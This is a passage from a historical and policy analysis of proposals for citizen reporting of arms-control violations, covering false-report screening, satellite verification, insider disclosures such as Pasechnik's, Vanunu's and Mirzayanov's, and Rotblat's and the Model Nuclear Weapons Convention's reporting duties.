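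In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), the legal scholar Louis Henkin found no major constitutional barriers to inspection, according to *International Inspection*. But he was struck that full access for inspectors might virtually abolish security classification, and with it prosecutions for espionage, and he felt "an air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in discussing it. *Individual Responsibility Under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*, a law journal article, is more cautious, saying that an outside authority that made or enforced rules for American citizens might raise substantial constitutional questions, even if it worked through American institutions. Bohn's version would have avoided much of this difficulty, because Congress would have created the duty to report.

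Soviet law was harsher. Under Article 64 of the Russian republic's 1960 criminal code, treason included giving a state secret to a foreign state, fleeing abroad, or refusing to come home, and the maximum penalty was death. If an engineer reported a missile and then accepted asylum, both acts could therefore have counted as treason. Portnoy's doubts about resettlement drew on the discussion of Soviet emigration policy in *Disarmament Inspection under Soviet Law* (1967), by the American scholars Harold Berman and Peter Maggs. Portnoy added that repealing such laws would not be enough, because the Communist Party's own disciplinary procedures stood above state law.

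A reporter today would still be in serious trouble in all three of the largest military powers:

- **United States.** The Espionage Act covers giving defence information to a foreign government or its citizens with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life, or death if the information directly concerns nuclear weapons. Whistleblower laws protect employees who take classified concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but not those who take them to an international inspectorate.
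- **Russia.** Article 275 of the criminal code counts passing state secrets to an international organisation as treason, and since 2023 the maximum sentence has been life. Another law forbids officials to classify facts about their own lawbreaking, which might give a reporter a defence on paper. But the treason article also covers "other assistance" to an international organisation acting against Russia's security, and that need not involve a secret.
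- **China.** Article 111 of the criminal law covers unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but the gravest cases can bring life imprisonment or death.

None of these provisions makes an exception for reporting a treaty violation to inspectors. Still, secrecy law better explains why individuals stayed silent than why governments did not adopt the scheme. Governments write these laws, and the proposals of 1958 to 1962 would have required them to make the exception.

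### Portnoy's four conditions

Even if governments had changed the law, citizen reporting might not have worked. Portnoy thought it needed enough people willing to report, a good chance that they would learn of a violation and recognise it, a safe channel for their reports, and an authority that could tell true reports from false ones.

Portnoy expected people's willingness to report to be the hardest thing to secure. In a 1964 survey that Galtung analysed, an overwhelming share of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and said they would take part. But Norway was a small democracy with no nuclear weapons to hide, so the survey adds little to Evan's poll. Portnoy put less faith in rewards and penalties than in people's belief that the treaty was good for their country and for themselves. He cited a study of arms treaties between the world wars, which found that states broke the treaties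 imposed on them and mostly kept those they had negotiated. That fits the German case, although the imposed treaties also had more inspectors, who would have caught more of the violations.

To give citizens a way to report, Galtung asked his scientific colleagues to design a radio that could send and receive on the authority's wavelength and would be given free to every household. Portnoy rejected this for the same reason he rejected Bohn's telephone offices. Police with direction-finding equipment might also have located anyone who used the radio to send a report.

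Whether enough people would know of a violation depended on what the treaty allowed. Portnoy considered a freeze that left each superpower with over 1,000 missile launchers on land and over 500 at sea. To gain a real advantage, a cheating government would have to build so many more that thousands of its citizens would know. Under a complete ban, even three or four bombs small enough to carry in suitcases could make cheating worthwhile, and a few scientists and politicians might be able to put them together.

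Citizen reporting had less to add when a treaty set high limits or banned a weapon entirely. Under high limits, a violation large enough to matter would have many witnesses, but satellites would probably see it anyway. Under a total ban, a violation could be as small as a hidden store, which satellites and witnesses both tend to miss. Reporting had most to add between these extremes, where a violation involved many people but was not visible from above. Portnoy pointed to research and production. Satellites and seismographs mainly detected weapons once a state had begun to test or deploy them, whereas a worker could report a forbidden design years earlier, when other governments still had time to respond.

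### False reports

Supporters of inspection by the people had mentioned false reports, but Portnoy complained that none had tried to solve the problem. He worried that a large number of reports would slow the inspectors down, and that ambiguous ones would cause one international crisis after another. Pool expected confidential contact with foreigners to release a stream of "rumors, gripes, and disaffection" from Soviet citizens, and inspectors would have had to find the true reports in it.

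Suppose a country has 200 million adults and one in 100,000 sends in a mistaken or malicious report each year. The inspectorate receives 2,000 false reports a year. If the country has a secret weapons programme and five people report it, only about one report in 400 is true. Inspectors who visited the sites named in 13 randomly chosen reports would have about a 3 per cent chance of following up a true one.

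Portnoy modelled his remedy on the European Commission on Human Rights, which screened individuals' complaints against their governments in stages. The first stage removed about 95 per cent of the complaints. The Commission rejected about 150 more after hearing from the government concerned, and only about 18 cases went on to the European Court of Human Rights or the Committee of Ministers, a political body.

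His version for arms control had three steps. The authority would pass reports about one country to a rival power, which would compare them with its satellite images and other intelligence, and drop most of them. The rival would then raise any serious report with the accused government, which could explain itself, produce documents or, if necessary, let inspectors visit. If the government neither cleared itself nor corrected the violation, it would face sanctions.

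In the example, suppose the rival's check removes 95 per cent of the false reports, roughly the Commission's rate, and mistakenly removes one in five of the true ones. Suppose the government's explanations then remove nine in ten of the remaining false reports and one in four of the remaining true ones.

| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
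| After the rival's check | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| After the government's explanation | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Three of the thirteen inspections would now be at the right place. The rival has a 60 per cent chance of keeping each true report, so if its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps at least one of the five is about 99 per cent. But the errors may well not be independent, because if all five people report the same warehouse and satellite images show nothing odd there, the rival may drop all five reports.

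The filter is therefore fairly good at finding violations, but it does little about the crises. With the same number of false reports, an honest government would have to answer 100 accusations a year and admit ten inspections that found no violation. The Commission had a lighter load, since it received 4,600 applications in 17 years, or about 270 a year from all its member states together. It also dealt mostly with governments that were not enemies.

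A rival power has the satellites and spies to check a report, but using it as the first filter creates another problem. A Soviet engineer who wrote to the inspectorate would in effect be writing to Washington, and it would be hard to persuade him, or a Soviet court, that this wasn't espionage. Portnoy conceded that reports might also reveal legitimate military secrets, and that a rival might demand an inspection which the accused government saw as spying. He wanted citizen reporting to begin as a supplement to other methods, with states relying on it more only as they gained confidence in the procedure.

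The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests the International Criminal Court as a model. Anyone may send the court's prosecutor information about a crime, and the prosecutor opens an investigation only if there is a reasonable basis for one. An arms inspectorate that worked this way could keep the rival power from seeing informants' letters. But unless it had its own satellites or used other states' intelligence, it would have less evidence to check the letters against, and more false reports would get through.

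### Satellites and smaller treaties

By the time Portnoy wrote, the two governments could watch each other by satellite, which avoided most of these problems. The Soviet Union at first condemned American reconnaissance satellites as a violation of its airspace, then quietly dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* gives as the most likely reason that Soviet leaders realised their own satellites would be just as useful to them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), was the first to mention "national technical means" of verification. Both the treaty and the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles forbade each side to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them.

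Satellites suited governments better than citizen reporting did, because they did not test anyone's loyalty and the government that owned them decided who saw the pictures. Governments could also use satellites without admitting it publicly, whereas inspection by the people depended on publicity. From 1961 until 1978 American officials would not publicly acknowledge that they were photographing the Soviet Union, which SIPRI thinks made the practice easier for Moscow to tolerate.

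The aims of arms control had also changed. Melman, Clark and Sohn had designed their schemes for the abolition of whole classes of weapons, where a hidden stockpile could be decisive. SIPRI says that Soviet proposals for general and complete disarmament had no chance of success, and that most American negotiators thought such disarmament wholly unrealistic. From 1963 the American and Soviet governments concentrated on smaller agreements that they could check from a distance. A few hidden missiles mattered less when each side was allowed more than a thousand.

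If governments passed over citizen reporting only because satellites made it unnecessary, they should have shown some interest in it where satellites failed. Portnoy gave the example of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different places. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and an inspector could tell only from a few feet away, but the people who fitted the warheads knew the number. Portnoy proposed a ban on testing, which each side could check from outside, and a ban on deployment, which citizens would help to check. United Nations staff would sort the citizens' letters, and each government would plant test letters in the other's post.

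Neither government took this up. According to SIPRI, the chief American negotiator at SALT, Gerard Smith, later wrote that President Nixon had told his delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a MIRV ban. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. The 1972 agreements put no limit on MIRVs, which satellites couldn't see. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, avoided the need to see them by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them.

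Galtung (1967), in *Two Approaches To Disarmament*, argued that negotiators modelled disarmament on domestic law, with rules, detection, judgment and punishment for states, and disregarded anything that didn't fit, including people's inspection of their own government. This may explain some of the neglect, but Clark and Sohn were lawyers, and their highly legalistic plan still included a duty to report. The MIRV case points more towards the view of the International Panel on Fissile Materials that the greatest obstacle is states' wish to keep their weapons, since a government that doesn't want a ban has no use for a better way to verify it.

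### What the inspections of 1987 show

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a test of the sovereignty explanation. After resisting intrusive inspection for decades, Moscow let American inspectors live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Neither Soviet secrecy nor the principle that foreigners must stay out of military sites had been a permanent obstacle.

The United States also proved reluctant to accept intrusive inspections. The US government had demanded the right to inspect any suspected site, but it withdrew the demand in August 1987, when the Soviet government seemed ready to accept it. The official reason was that a complete ban on the missiles would be easier to check. American intelligence agencies and arms companies had also disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors at their secret sites. The final treaty allowed inspections only at sites on an agreed list.

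In 1987 both governments accepted a limited intrusion, in which they knew who the inspectors were, where they could go and when they would leave. Citizen reporting had no such limits, because any worker at any site could decide to tell the inspectors something. The treaty therefore weakens the claim that governments refused citizen reporting to keep foreigners off their territory, but not the claim that they refused it to control what their own people told foreigners.

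That second kind of control was probably the decisive obstacle. Satellites and more modest treaties explain why people stopped discussing the idea in the 1960s, since together they removed the problem it was meant to solve. They don't explain why governments still avoided it when satellites fell short, or after agreeing to a complete ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, but a representative of the inspected government must be present. Unwillingness to disarm can't be the whole explanation either, because none of the states that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 had nuclear weapons, and they still did not agree to a clause on citizen reporting.

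## What insiders in secret weapons programmes did

No major arms treaty has given insiders a protected way to report their own government, but some insiders have revealed secret weapons programmes anyway. Their actions are the closest thing to a test of Melman's claim that a large programme can't stay secret because somebody will talk. Four programmes are fairly well documented: the American project that built the first atomic bombs, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Israel's nuclear weapons plant, and Russian work on new nerve agents. Only the Soviet biological programme clearly broke a treaty then in force.

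### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was high. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates from personnel records that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, about a fifth of the construction workforce turned over every month.

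Very few of these people knew what the project was for. Life magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen understood all of it and perhaps a thousand others knew that it involved atoms. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, most workers didn't know what their plant made. Officials divided up the blueprints, had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places, and split orders for raw materials among several firms. They gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what it made. Workers there who read a published list of warning signs, like the one Melman wanted, would have had to weigh it against that cover story.

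This secrecy may have slowed the work. Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if scientists in different compartments had been able to put their findings together. He was a fierce critic of the policy, so his figure may be too high, but hiding a programme this way probably does slow it down.

The public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it on Hiroshima in August 1945, although people had talked before then. Security agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, or about one for every 320 people who worked on the project. Most of the leaks were careless. Agents traced a series of sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a guarded city at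 Los Alamos, named Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of explosions. General Groves stopped other publications from following up the story, and considered having the reporter drafted until he learned the man was in his sixties. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) thinks luck helped keep the secret.

The Soviet Union learned much more. By February 1943 American agents knew that it was getting information from the project's Berkeley laboratory, and they soon identified the people responsible. But they learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was not arrested until 1950, and the public did not learn about Theodore Hall, another physicist, for decades. The project's official history nevertheless gave a flattering account of its counterintelligence, on a page that the Department of Energy at first left out of the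 declassified version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

Fuchs went to prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in the spying. Hall never faced trial. The American project continued, and the spies' information may have saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, though some historians doubt it.

If about 3,000 people at Los Alamos knew something worth passing to Moscow, the three best-known spies there (Fuchs, Hall and the army sergeant David Greenglass) were one in a thousand. That is ten times the rate assumed earlier for Melman's missile workers. But these men were helping another state build a weapon, and people willing to do that might not be the ones who would report a treaty violation.

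It is also hard to tell why everyone else stayed silent. LIFE noted that workers faced up to ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine for talking, but the official history attributed their discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. They had no treaty to uphold, and most of them supported the war their country was fighting. Even among the scientists who knew the project's purpose, few questioned continuing when Germany was close to defeat, according to CERN Courier.

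### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Around the time it was signed, Soviet leaders decided to build a new programme based on genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Spectator (1993) put Biopreparat's staff at 25,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, later told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 people at 40 sites, and that the organisation made up more than half of the whole programme.

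Nobody has a good count of how many people at Biopreparat understood its purpose. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and they would have been best placed to guess. But vaccine work uses many of the same microbes and machines, so a technician could easily have believed the cover story. Zilinskas found that even managers lacked the clearance to know about the most important decisions. Scientists still learned a good deal from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments, which is partly why they could reveal so much later.

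Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme well before anyone defected from it. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for fourteen years before an insider defected. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him in a safe house over several years.

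Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague, Ebola and other diseases (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). The network was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The public heard almost nothing about it at first, and his name did not appear in the British press until January 1993. British and American leaders raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev at summit meetings, and he flatly denied it. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four of the sites, where their hosts hid as much as they could.

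The Soviet Union dissolved that December. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. Pasechnik's information had given Western governments specific questions to ask, but the admission came only after the government that had lied about the programme was gone. Alibek defected later in 1992 and gave many more details. Neither man went to prison. Pasechnik lived in Britain until his death in 2001, and Alibek settled in the United States.

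Zilinskas notes that the Soviet documents remain classified and that most public information comes from former Biopreparat staff, so less is known about the military side. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claim that the programme was purely defensive.

### Israel's weapons plant

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Machon 2, an underground plant at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, from 1977 to 1985. He said about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees were allowed inside. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) reported that the plant had been producing atomic warheads for twenty years.

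Vanunu lost his job in 1985. The Center for Israel Education's *Nuclear Leaker Vanunu Returns to Israel* attributes the dismissal to his political views. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*, he secretly took 57 photographs inside the nuclear research centre before he left. He later offered his story to The Sunday Times.

The newspaper brought Vanunu to London and questioned him for nearly three weeks while it checked his claims. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account from the newspaper's side, describes him growing irritated at the delay and going for walks alone. On one walk he met a woman who called herself Cindy and worked for Mossad, the Israeli secret service. She persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September 1986, where Israeli agents seized him and took him to Israel by ship. The newspaper published its article on 5 October. Vanunu revealed the kidnapping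 by writing the details on his palm and pressing it to the window of a prison van, as the Macau Daily Times recounts.

An Israeli court sentenced Mordechai Vanunu to eighteen years in prison for treason and espionage. He spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement, according to Right Livelihood's *Mordechai Vanunu*. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for breaking these restrictions, according to Amnesty International (2014).

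Other governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's account changed the estimate of how many. He knew the plant well but couldn't count the warheads. The Sunday Times worked from the plutonium production he described and estimated that Israel had 100 to 200, much higher than most earlier estimates. Recent outside estimates are usually about 90. The programme continued, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has the weapons.

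### Russia's new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a Moscow institute that had worked since the early 1970s on a family of nerve agents called Novichok. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff knew about the agents. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the institute was so secret that employees could not legally say where they worked.

The secret lasted about twenty years. The institute dismissed Mirzayanov after he became active in Russia's democratic movement, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published an article in the weekly Moscow News alleging that Russia had continued to develop chemical weapons. Mirzayanov also spoke to the Baltimore Sun.

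Security officers detained both men that October. They released Fedorov after a day (*Scientists Arrested For Article*, The Moscow Times) and Mirzayanov after eleven, when reform-minded members of parliament intervened (Waller, 2016). Mirzayanov later went back to jail and stood trial in 1994 on a charge whose details were a state secret. The officers also interrogated the American reporter he had spoken to, who described the experience in the NZ Herald. The chief prosecutor dropped the case in March 1994. *Novichok on Trial* (Wise, 1994) attributes this largely to Western pressure. Mirzayanov has lived in the United States since 1996.

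Sources disagree about whether he had revealed a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993. The Independent reported that the research contradicted promises by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but broke no international agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* mentioned an apparent breach of an earlier agreement with the United States. Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament said that Russia had followed the agreed rules.

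The prosecution made the article more believable, since a state has little reason to charge someone with revealing a secret that doesn't exist. But the disclosure had little effect on the new treaty. The convention forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but many of its declarations and routine inspections depend on lists of named substances. Mirzayanov argued that Russian secrecy had kept the Novichok agents off those lists. The member states added them only in 2019, the year after someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Proekt reported that the Russian foreign ministry was still denying in 2018 that Novichok existed.

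### Numbers and knowledge

| | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological weapons | Israeli weapons plant | Russian nerve agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 125,000 at peak, about 485,000 in all by August 1945 | 25,000 to 32,000 in Biopreparat, with more elsewhere | About 2,700 at Dimona | Unclear |
| People who knew the purpose | A few dozen fully, about 1,000 partly | Unclear | About 150 had access | Unclear |
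| Treaty in force broken | None | Biological Weapons Convention | None | Disputed |
| How long the secret held | Under a year from Soviet intelligence, three years from the public | 14 years after the treaty took effect | About 20 years | About 20 years |
| Who spoke, and to whom | Fuchs, Hall and others, to the Soviet Union | Pasechnik to Britain, Alibek to the United States | Vanunu, to a newspaper | Mirzayanov, to newspapers |
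| What happened to them | Prison or execution for some, nothing for Hall | New lives in the West | Kidnapping and 18 years in prison | Two spells in jail, then charges dropped |
| What happened to the programme | Continued | Russia admitted it and ordered it to stop in 1992 | Continued | Russia still denied it in 2018 |

The size of a workforce is a poor guide to how long it will keep a secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) put the chance of exposure, deliberate or accidental, at about four in a million per person per year, and concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. The reporting formula can turn that rate into predictions for these programmes.

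The formula gives a 78 per cent chance of exposure over three years if it is applied to all 125,000 people employed on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but about 1 per cent if it is applied only to the thousand or so who knew that the project involved atoms. For a Soviet programme of 50,000 people, the chance of exposure over fourteen years would be 94 per cent if all of them understood the programme, but 20 per cent if only 4,000 did. The Correspondent raises this objection to Grimes's work, asking how many of the people involved in a supposed conspiracy would really know about it.

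The rate also fits Vanunu's case badly. With 150 people over twenty years, the chance of exposure is again only about 1 per cent, yet he exposed the programme. This suggests that people differ too much for a single average to be useful, though one disclosure can't prove the rate wrong. Vanunu had strong political objections, a grievance and a camera. A security officer would worry more about a few such people than about the total number, and anyone designing a reporting scheme should also focus on them.

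Compartmentalisation worked best in the Manhattan Project, where most of the staff were builders and plant operators who never needed to know the project's purpose. It worked less well among scientists, who had to understand the weapon to design it. Fuchs, Hall, Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov were scientists, which supports Rotblat's view that scientists are the key group, though Vanunu and Greenglass were not scientists.

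### Fear and the lack of anywhere to report

Vanunu and Mirzayanov had already lost their jobs when they spoke, and Pasechnik was abroad, so their employers had lost much of their hold over them. The atomic spies passed on secrets while still at work, but they did so covertly and did not expect to be found out. Melman imagined a worker posting a letter and going back to the factory, but former employees may be a better source. A treaty could help them by protecting their right to travel and to meet inspectors.

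Fear probably kept others quiet, but its effect is hard to separate from that of agreement with the programme. No other Dimona worker is known to have made a comparable disclosure since 1986. Vanunu's punishment could explain that, but so could tighter security or many Israelis' belief that their country needs nuclear weapons.

None of these people had an international inspectorate to go to. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had one. It lets a state that suspects a violation complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but it gives individuals no way to complain. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect Machon 2. The OPCW did not begin work until 1997, five years after Mirzayanov's article. The four cases therefore can't show how many people would have used a lawful channel. More people might have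 come forward if they could have done so without becoming defectors or criminals in their own eyes.

Pasechnik and Alibek, who defected to rival governments, were much safer than Vanunu and Mirzayanov, who went to the press. Britain could get Pasechnik out of France within hours, and it had a safe house and a reason to protect him. The Sunday Times could not keep Vanunu safe for the three weeks it spent checking his story. An inspectorate would also need time to check an informant's story, and because it has no territory of its own, it would need a state willing to shelter the informant in the meantime. Without one, a frightened scientist would do better to go to a foreign embassy.

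Whether a scientist goes to a rival government or to an inspectorate matters to the treaty as well as to the scientist. A rival government can keep a defector's evidence quiet for diplomatic reasons, as Britain and the United States largely did with Pasechnik's. Other parties to the treaty may suspect that government of exaggerating, and the accused government can call the defector a traitor. An inspectorate could check the same report on behalf of all the parties and would have less reason to withhold it. It would not necessarily get a better response, however. Allied inspectors in Weimar Germany knew a great deal about hidden weapons, and their governments did little about it.

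### The cases that are missing

These four programmes are famous partly because somebody talked about them, so they can't show how often insiders talk. Suppose governments had run twenty secret programmes of similar size and insiders had exposed four. A historian who could study only those four would find that every programme had leaked, when in fact only one in five had.

Grimes's rate has the same weakness because it comes from three American scandals that became public: the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme. According to the University of Oxford, Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people were involved and how long each secret lasted, which pushes the rate down. But this can't make up for leaving out secrets that nobody revealed, and nobody knows how many there are.

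The historical record also says little about people who kept quiet, even in programmes that were exposed. Historians know why Vanunu spoke because he explained himself. They know much less about his colleagues. Some may have approved of the work, while others may have been afraid, or had doubts but didn't know whom to tell. These groups would respond differently to a promise of protection, so it matters which was largest.

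A fairer sample would consist of programmes that the public learned about in some other way. The Manhattan Project belongs in it because the American government announced the bomb itself. So does South Africa's programme, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993, after the country had dismantled its bombs. No employee is known to have made it public first. Syria's undeclared chemical munitions stayed hidden until after the Assad government fell. Three cases are far too few to calculate a rate, and a worker may have told a foreign intelligence service about any of them without the public hearing of it. But they suggest that the famous leakers give too hopeful an impression of what insiders will do when a treaty offers them no protection.

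## Rotblat's revival and the nuclear ban treaty, 1992–2017

By the early 1990s Joseph Rotblat thought governments might at last agree to protect insiders who reported on them. He had worked on the Manhattan Project but left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He later helped found Pugwash and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War gave him hope that states would agree to abolish them and that a stronger United Nations could enforce the agreement.

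Iraq's nuclear program gave Rotblat a reason to distrust the usual checks. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, Iraq's undeclared work had gone on for years, mostly outside the scope of the IAEA's normal inspections. Rotblat feared that countries giving up real arsenals would be even harder to check, because they would know much more about making and hiding weapons.

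### Why zero is different

Rotblat thought existing technology could verify cuts down to a few per cent of the arsenals of the time, but not to zero. For other weapons, he wrote, checks that are 90 to 95 per cent effective are generally good enough. But in a disarmed world, a government with a few hidden nuclear weapons might be able to blackmail everyone else, so the error had to be very close to zero. He expected citizens' reports to reveal violations that the technology missed.

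Rotblat didn't work out how effective citizen reporting would have to be. If technical checks had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and citizens had a 50 per cent chance of exposing one that the checks missed, the combined chance would be 95 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, citizens would have to expose nine out of ten of those missed violations, including small stores with very few witnesses. Reporting could therefore improve the odds a good deal without providing the near-certainty he wanted.

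South Africa's experience supports his doubts about technical checks. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, by the Princeton researchers Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), points out that the country had only six bombs to account for and a cooperative government, yet the IAEA did not conclude until 2010, nineteen years after the first declaration, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Russia and the United States each had about 7,000 weapons when the paper was written.

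Rotblat expected reporting to work better for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, because people fear nuclear war and because a hidden arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities. The second reason holds for making bomb material but is much weaker for a finished stockpile. Reports might also have to come quickly. Mian and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that, after abolition, the former nuclear powers and probably a dozen or more other countries could build a dozen simple bombs in as little as a few months. That assumes they could get the material, but if they could, a worker who took six months to find the courage to report would be too late.

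### The duty and the scientists' register

Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting a right and a civic duty, and to require every party to write this into its own law. He drew on Clark and Sohn's article and on Bohn's proposal for national legislation, but applied them to nuclear weapons alone. An international authority would have monitoring offices in each country, and frequent advertisements would tell people how to contact the authority. He hoped education would build a loyalty to mankind, so that people would come to see reporting as natural.

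He expected governments to object that this infringed their sovereignty. He replied that every treaty does so to some extent, and that Britain had already accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. This is a fair precedent for the legal mechanism, but European law did not involve citizens revealing defence secrets. He also suggested testing the idea by putting a reporting clause into every treaty negotiated from then on, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did not include one.

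Rotblat also wanted scientists and engineers to set up watchdog organisations that would keep a register of specialists and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. The watchdogs would look for university projects without a good justification, large orders of certain equipment, and projects that hired more young scientists than their stated purpose required. He thought this would be easier once weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California had closed or switched to open research, because scientists would then know more about one another's work.

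In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But a change in one person's career is much weaker evidence than a whole field ceasing to publish. If a register listed 100,000 specialists, and one in twenty changed jobs or stopped publishing each year for ordinary reasons, the watchdogs would have 5,000 people to look into. If a secret programme recruited another 50, they would make up only about 1% of the names.

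The watchdogs would do better to look for clusters, such as ten metallurgists moving to the same small town. A government could avoid creating clusters by leaving its scientists in their usual posts and having them keep publishing. A public register would also show hostile governments whom to recruit or kill. Assassins have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010.

### Hoaxes, rewards and dictatorships

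Rotblat shared Portnoy's worry about false reports, and thought a government planning to cheat might send them to discredit the system. He proposed disregarding anonymous reports, investigating the good faith of anyone who gave a name before acting on what they said, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He acknowledged that the problem needed more study.

Rotblat's rule against anonymous reports is probably the weakest of his answers. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that many insiders will talk only if they can conceal who they are. In the earlier example, 400 people, each with a half per cent chance of reporting a violation, gave an 87 per cent chance of at least one report. If four in five of the people willing to report would do so only anonymously, Rotblat's rule would cut that chance to 33 per cent.

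In return, the rule would stop many pranks, but it would do little about government hoaxes, because a government can tell loyal employees to sign false reports with their real names. Rotblat compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which society has learned to live with. But airports don't ignore a specific warning just because the caller left no name. Inspectors could likewise check whether a particular warehouse held a warhead without knowing who had reported it, although being able to question the informant would help. The panel suggests that informants could send untraceable messages through computers in countries that don't censor the internet.

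Investigating an informant's good faith takes time, and even discreet questions to an employer or neighbour could give the informant away.

Rotblat was also wary of rewards. He was willing to cover expenses and thought money might help in some cases, but he wanted people to report out of moral obligation. Withholding rewards would remove one motive for lying, but an engineer who lost a career by reporting would need more than expenses.

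Rotblat's example of a dictatorship was Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If nearly every other state had joined the treaty and Iraq refused, the others would assume that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions and strict import controls. If Iraq joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report violations. He thought a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But people are unlikely to enter an office if they expect the secret police to be watching it.

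Iraq later provided a partial test, because UN inspectors ran a monitoring centre in Baghdad from 1994. The best-known insider to talk to them was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, but he did so only after fleeing to Jordan in 1995. He went back the following year, and his relatives killed him within days. Iraq had no law protecting people who reported, so the case can't show what such a law would have achieved. It suggests that helping insiders leave the country may matter more than opening an office there.

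### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

Other lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts turned the idea into legal text by drafting a model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica submitted to the UN in 1997. Ten years later, Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008). Under this version, states would destroy their weapons in five phases over about fifteen years, and a new international agency would check that they did.

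The convention's main rule on reporting reads, "Persons shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency." This duty would apply to companies as well as individuals and would override national security laws and employment contracts. States would also have to include the convention's requirements in training for relevant staff.

The convention fills several gaps in the Clark–Sohn article:

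- **Jobs.** Employers could not discriminate against people for reporting a suspected violation, which would protect engineers at private companies.
- **Appeals.** If a national authority ruled against someone because of information they had given the agency, that person could appeal to the agency, whose decision would be final.
- **Asylum.** Every other party would have to give asylum to informants who were in danger at home, though they would still have to get out of the country.
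- **Confessions.** People who had taken part in a violation might escape punishment if they confessed before the agency heard about it from another source.

The rule on confessions gives everyone in a secret programme a reason to report before a colleague does. But the agency would consider how serious each violation was when deciding a case, so the people who knew most might be least sure of escaping punishment.

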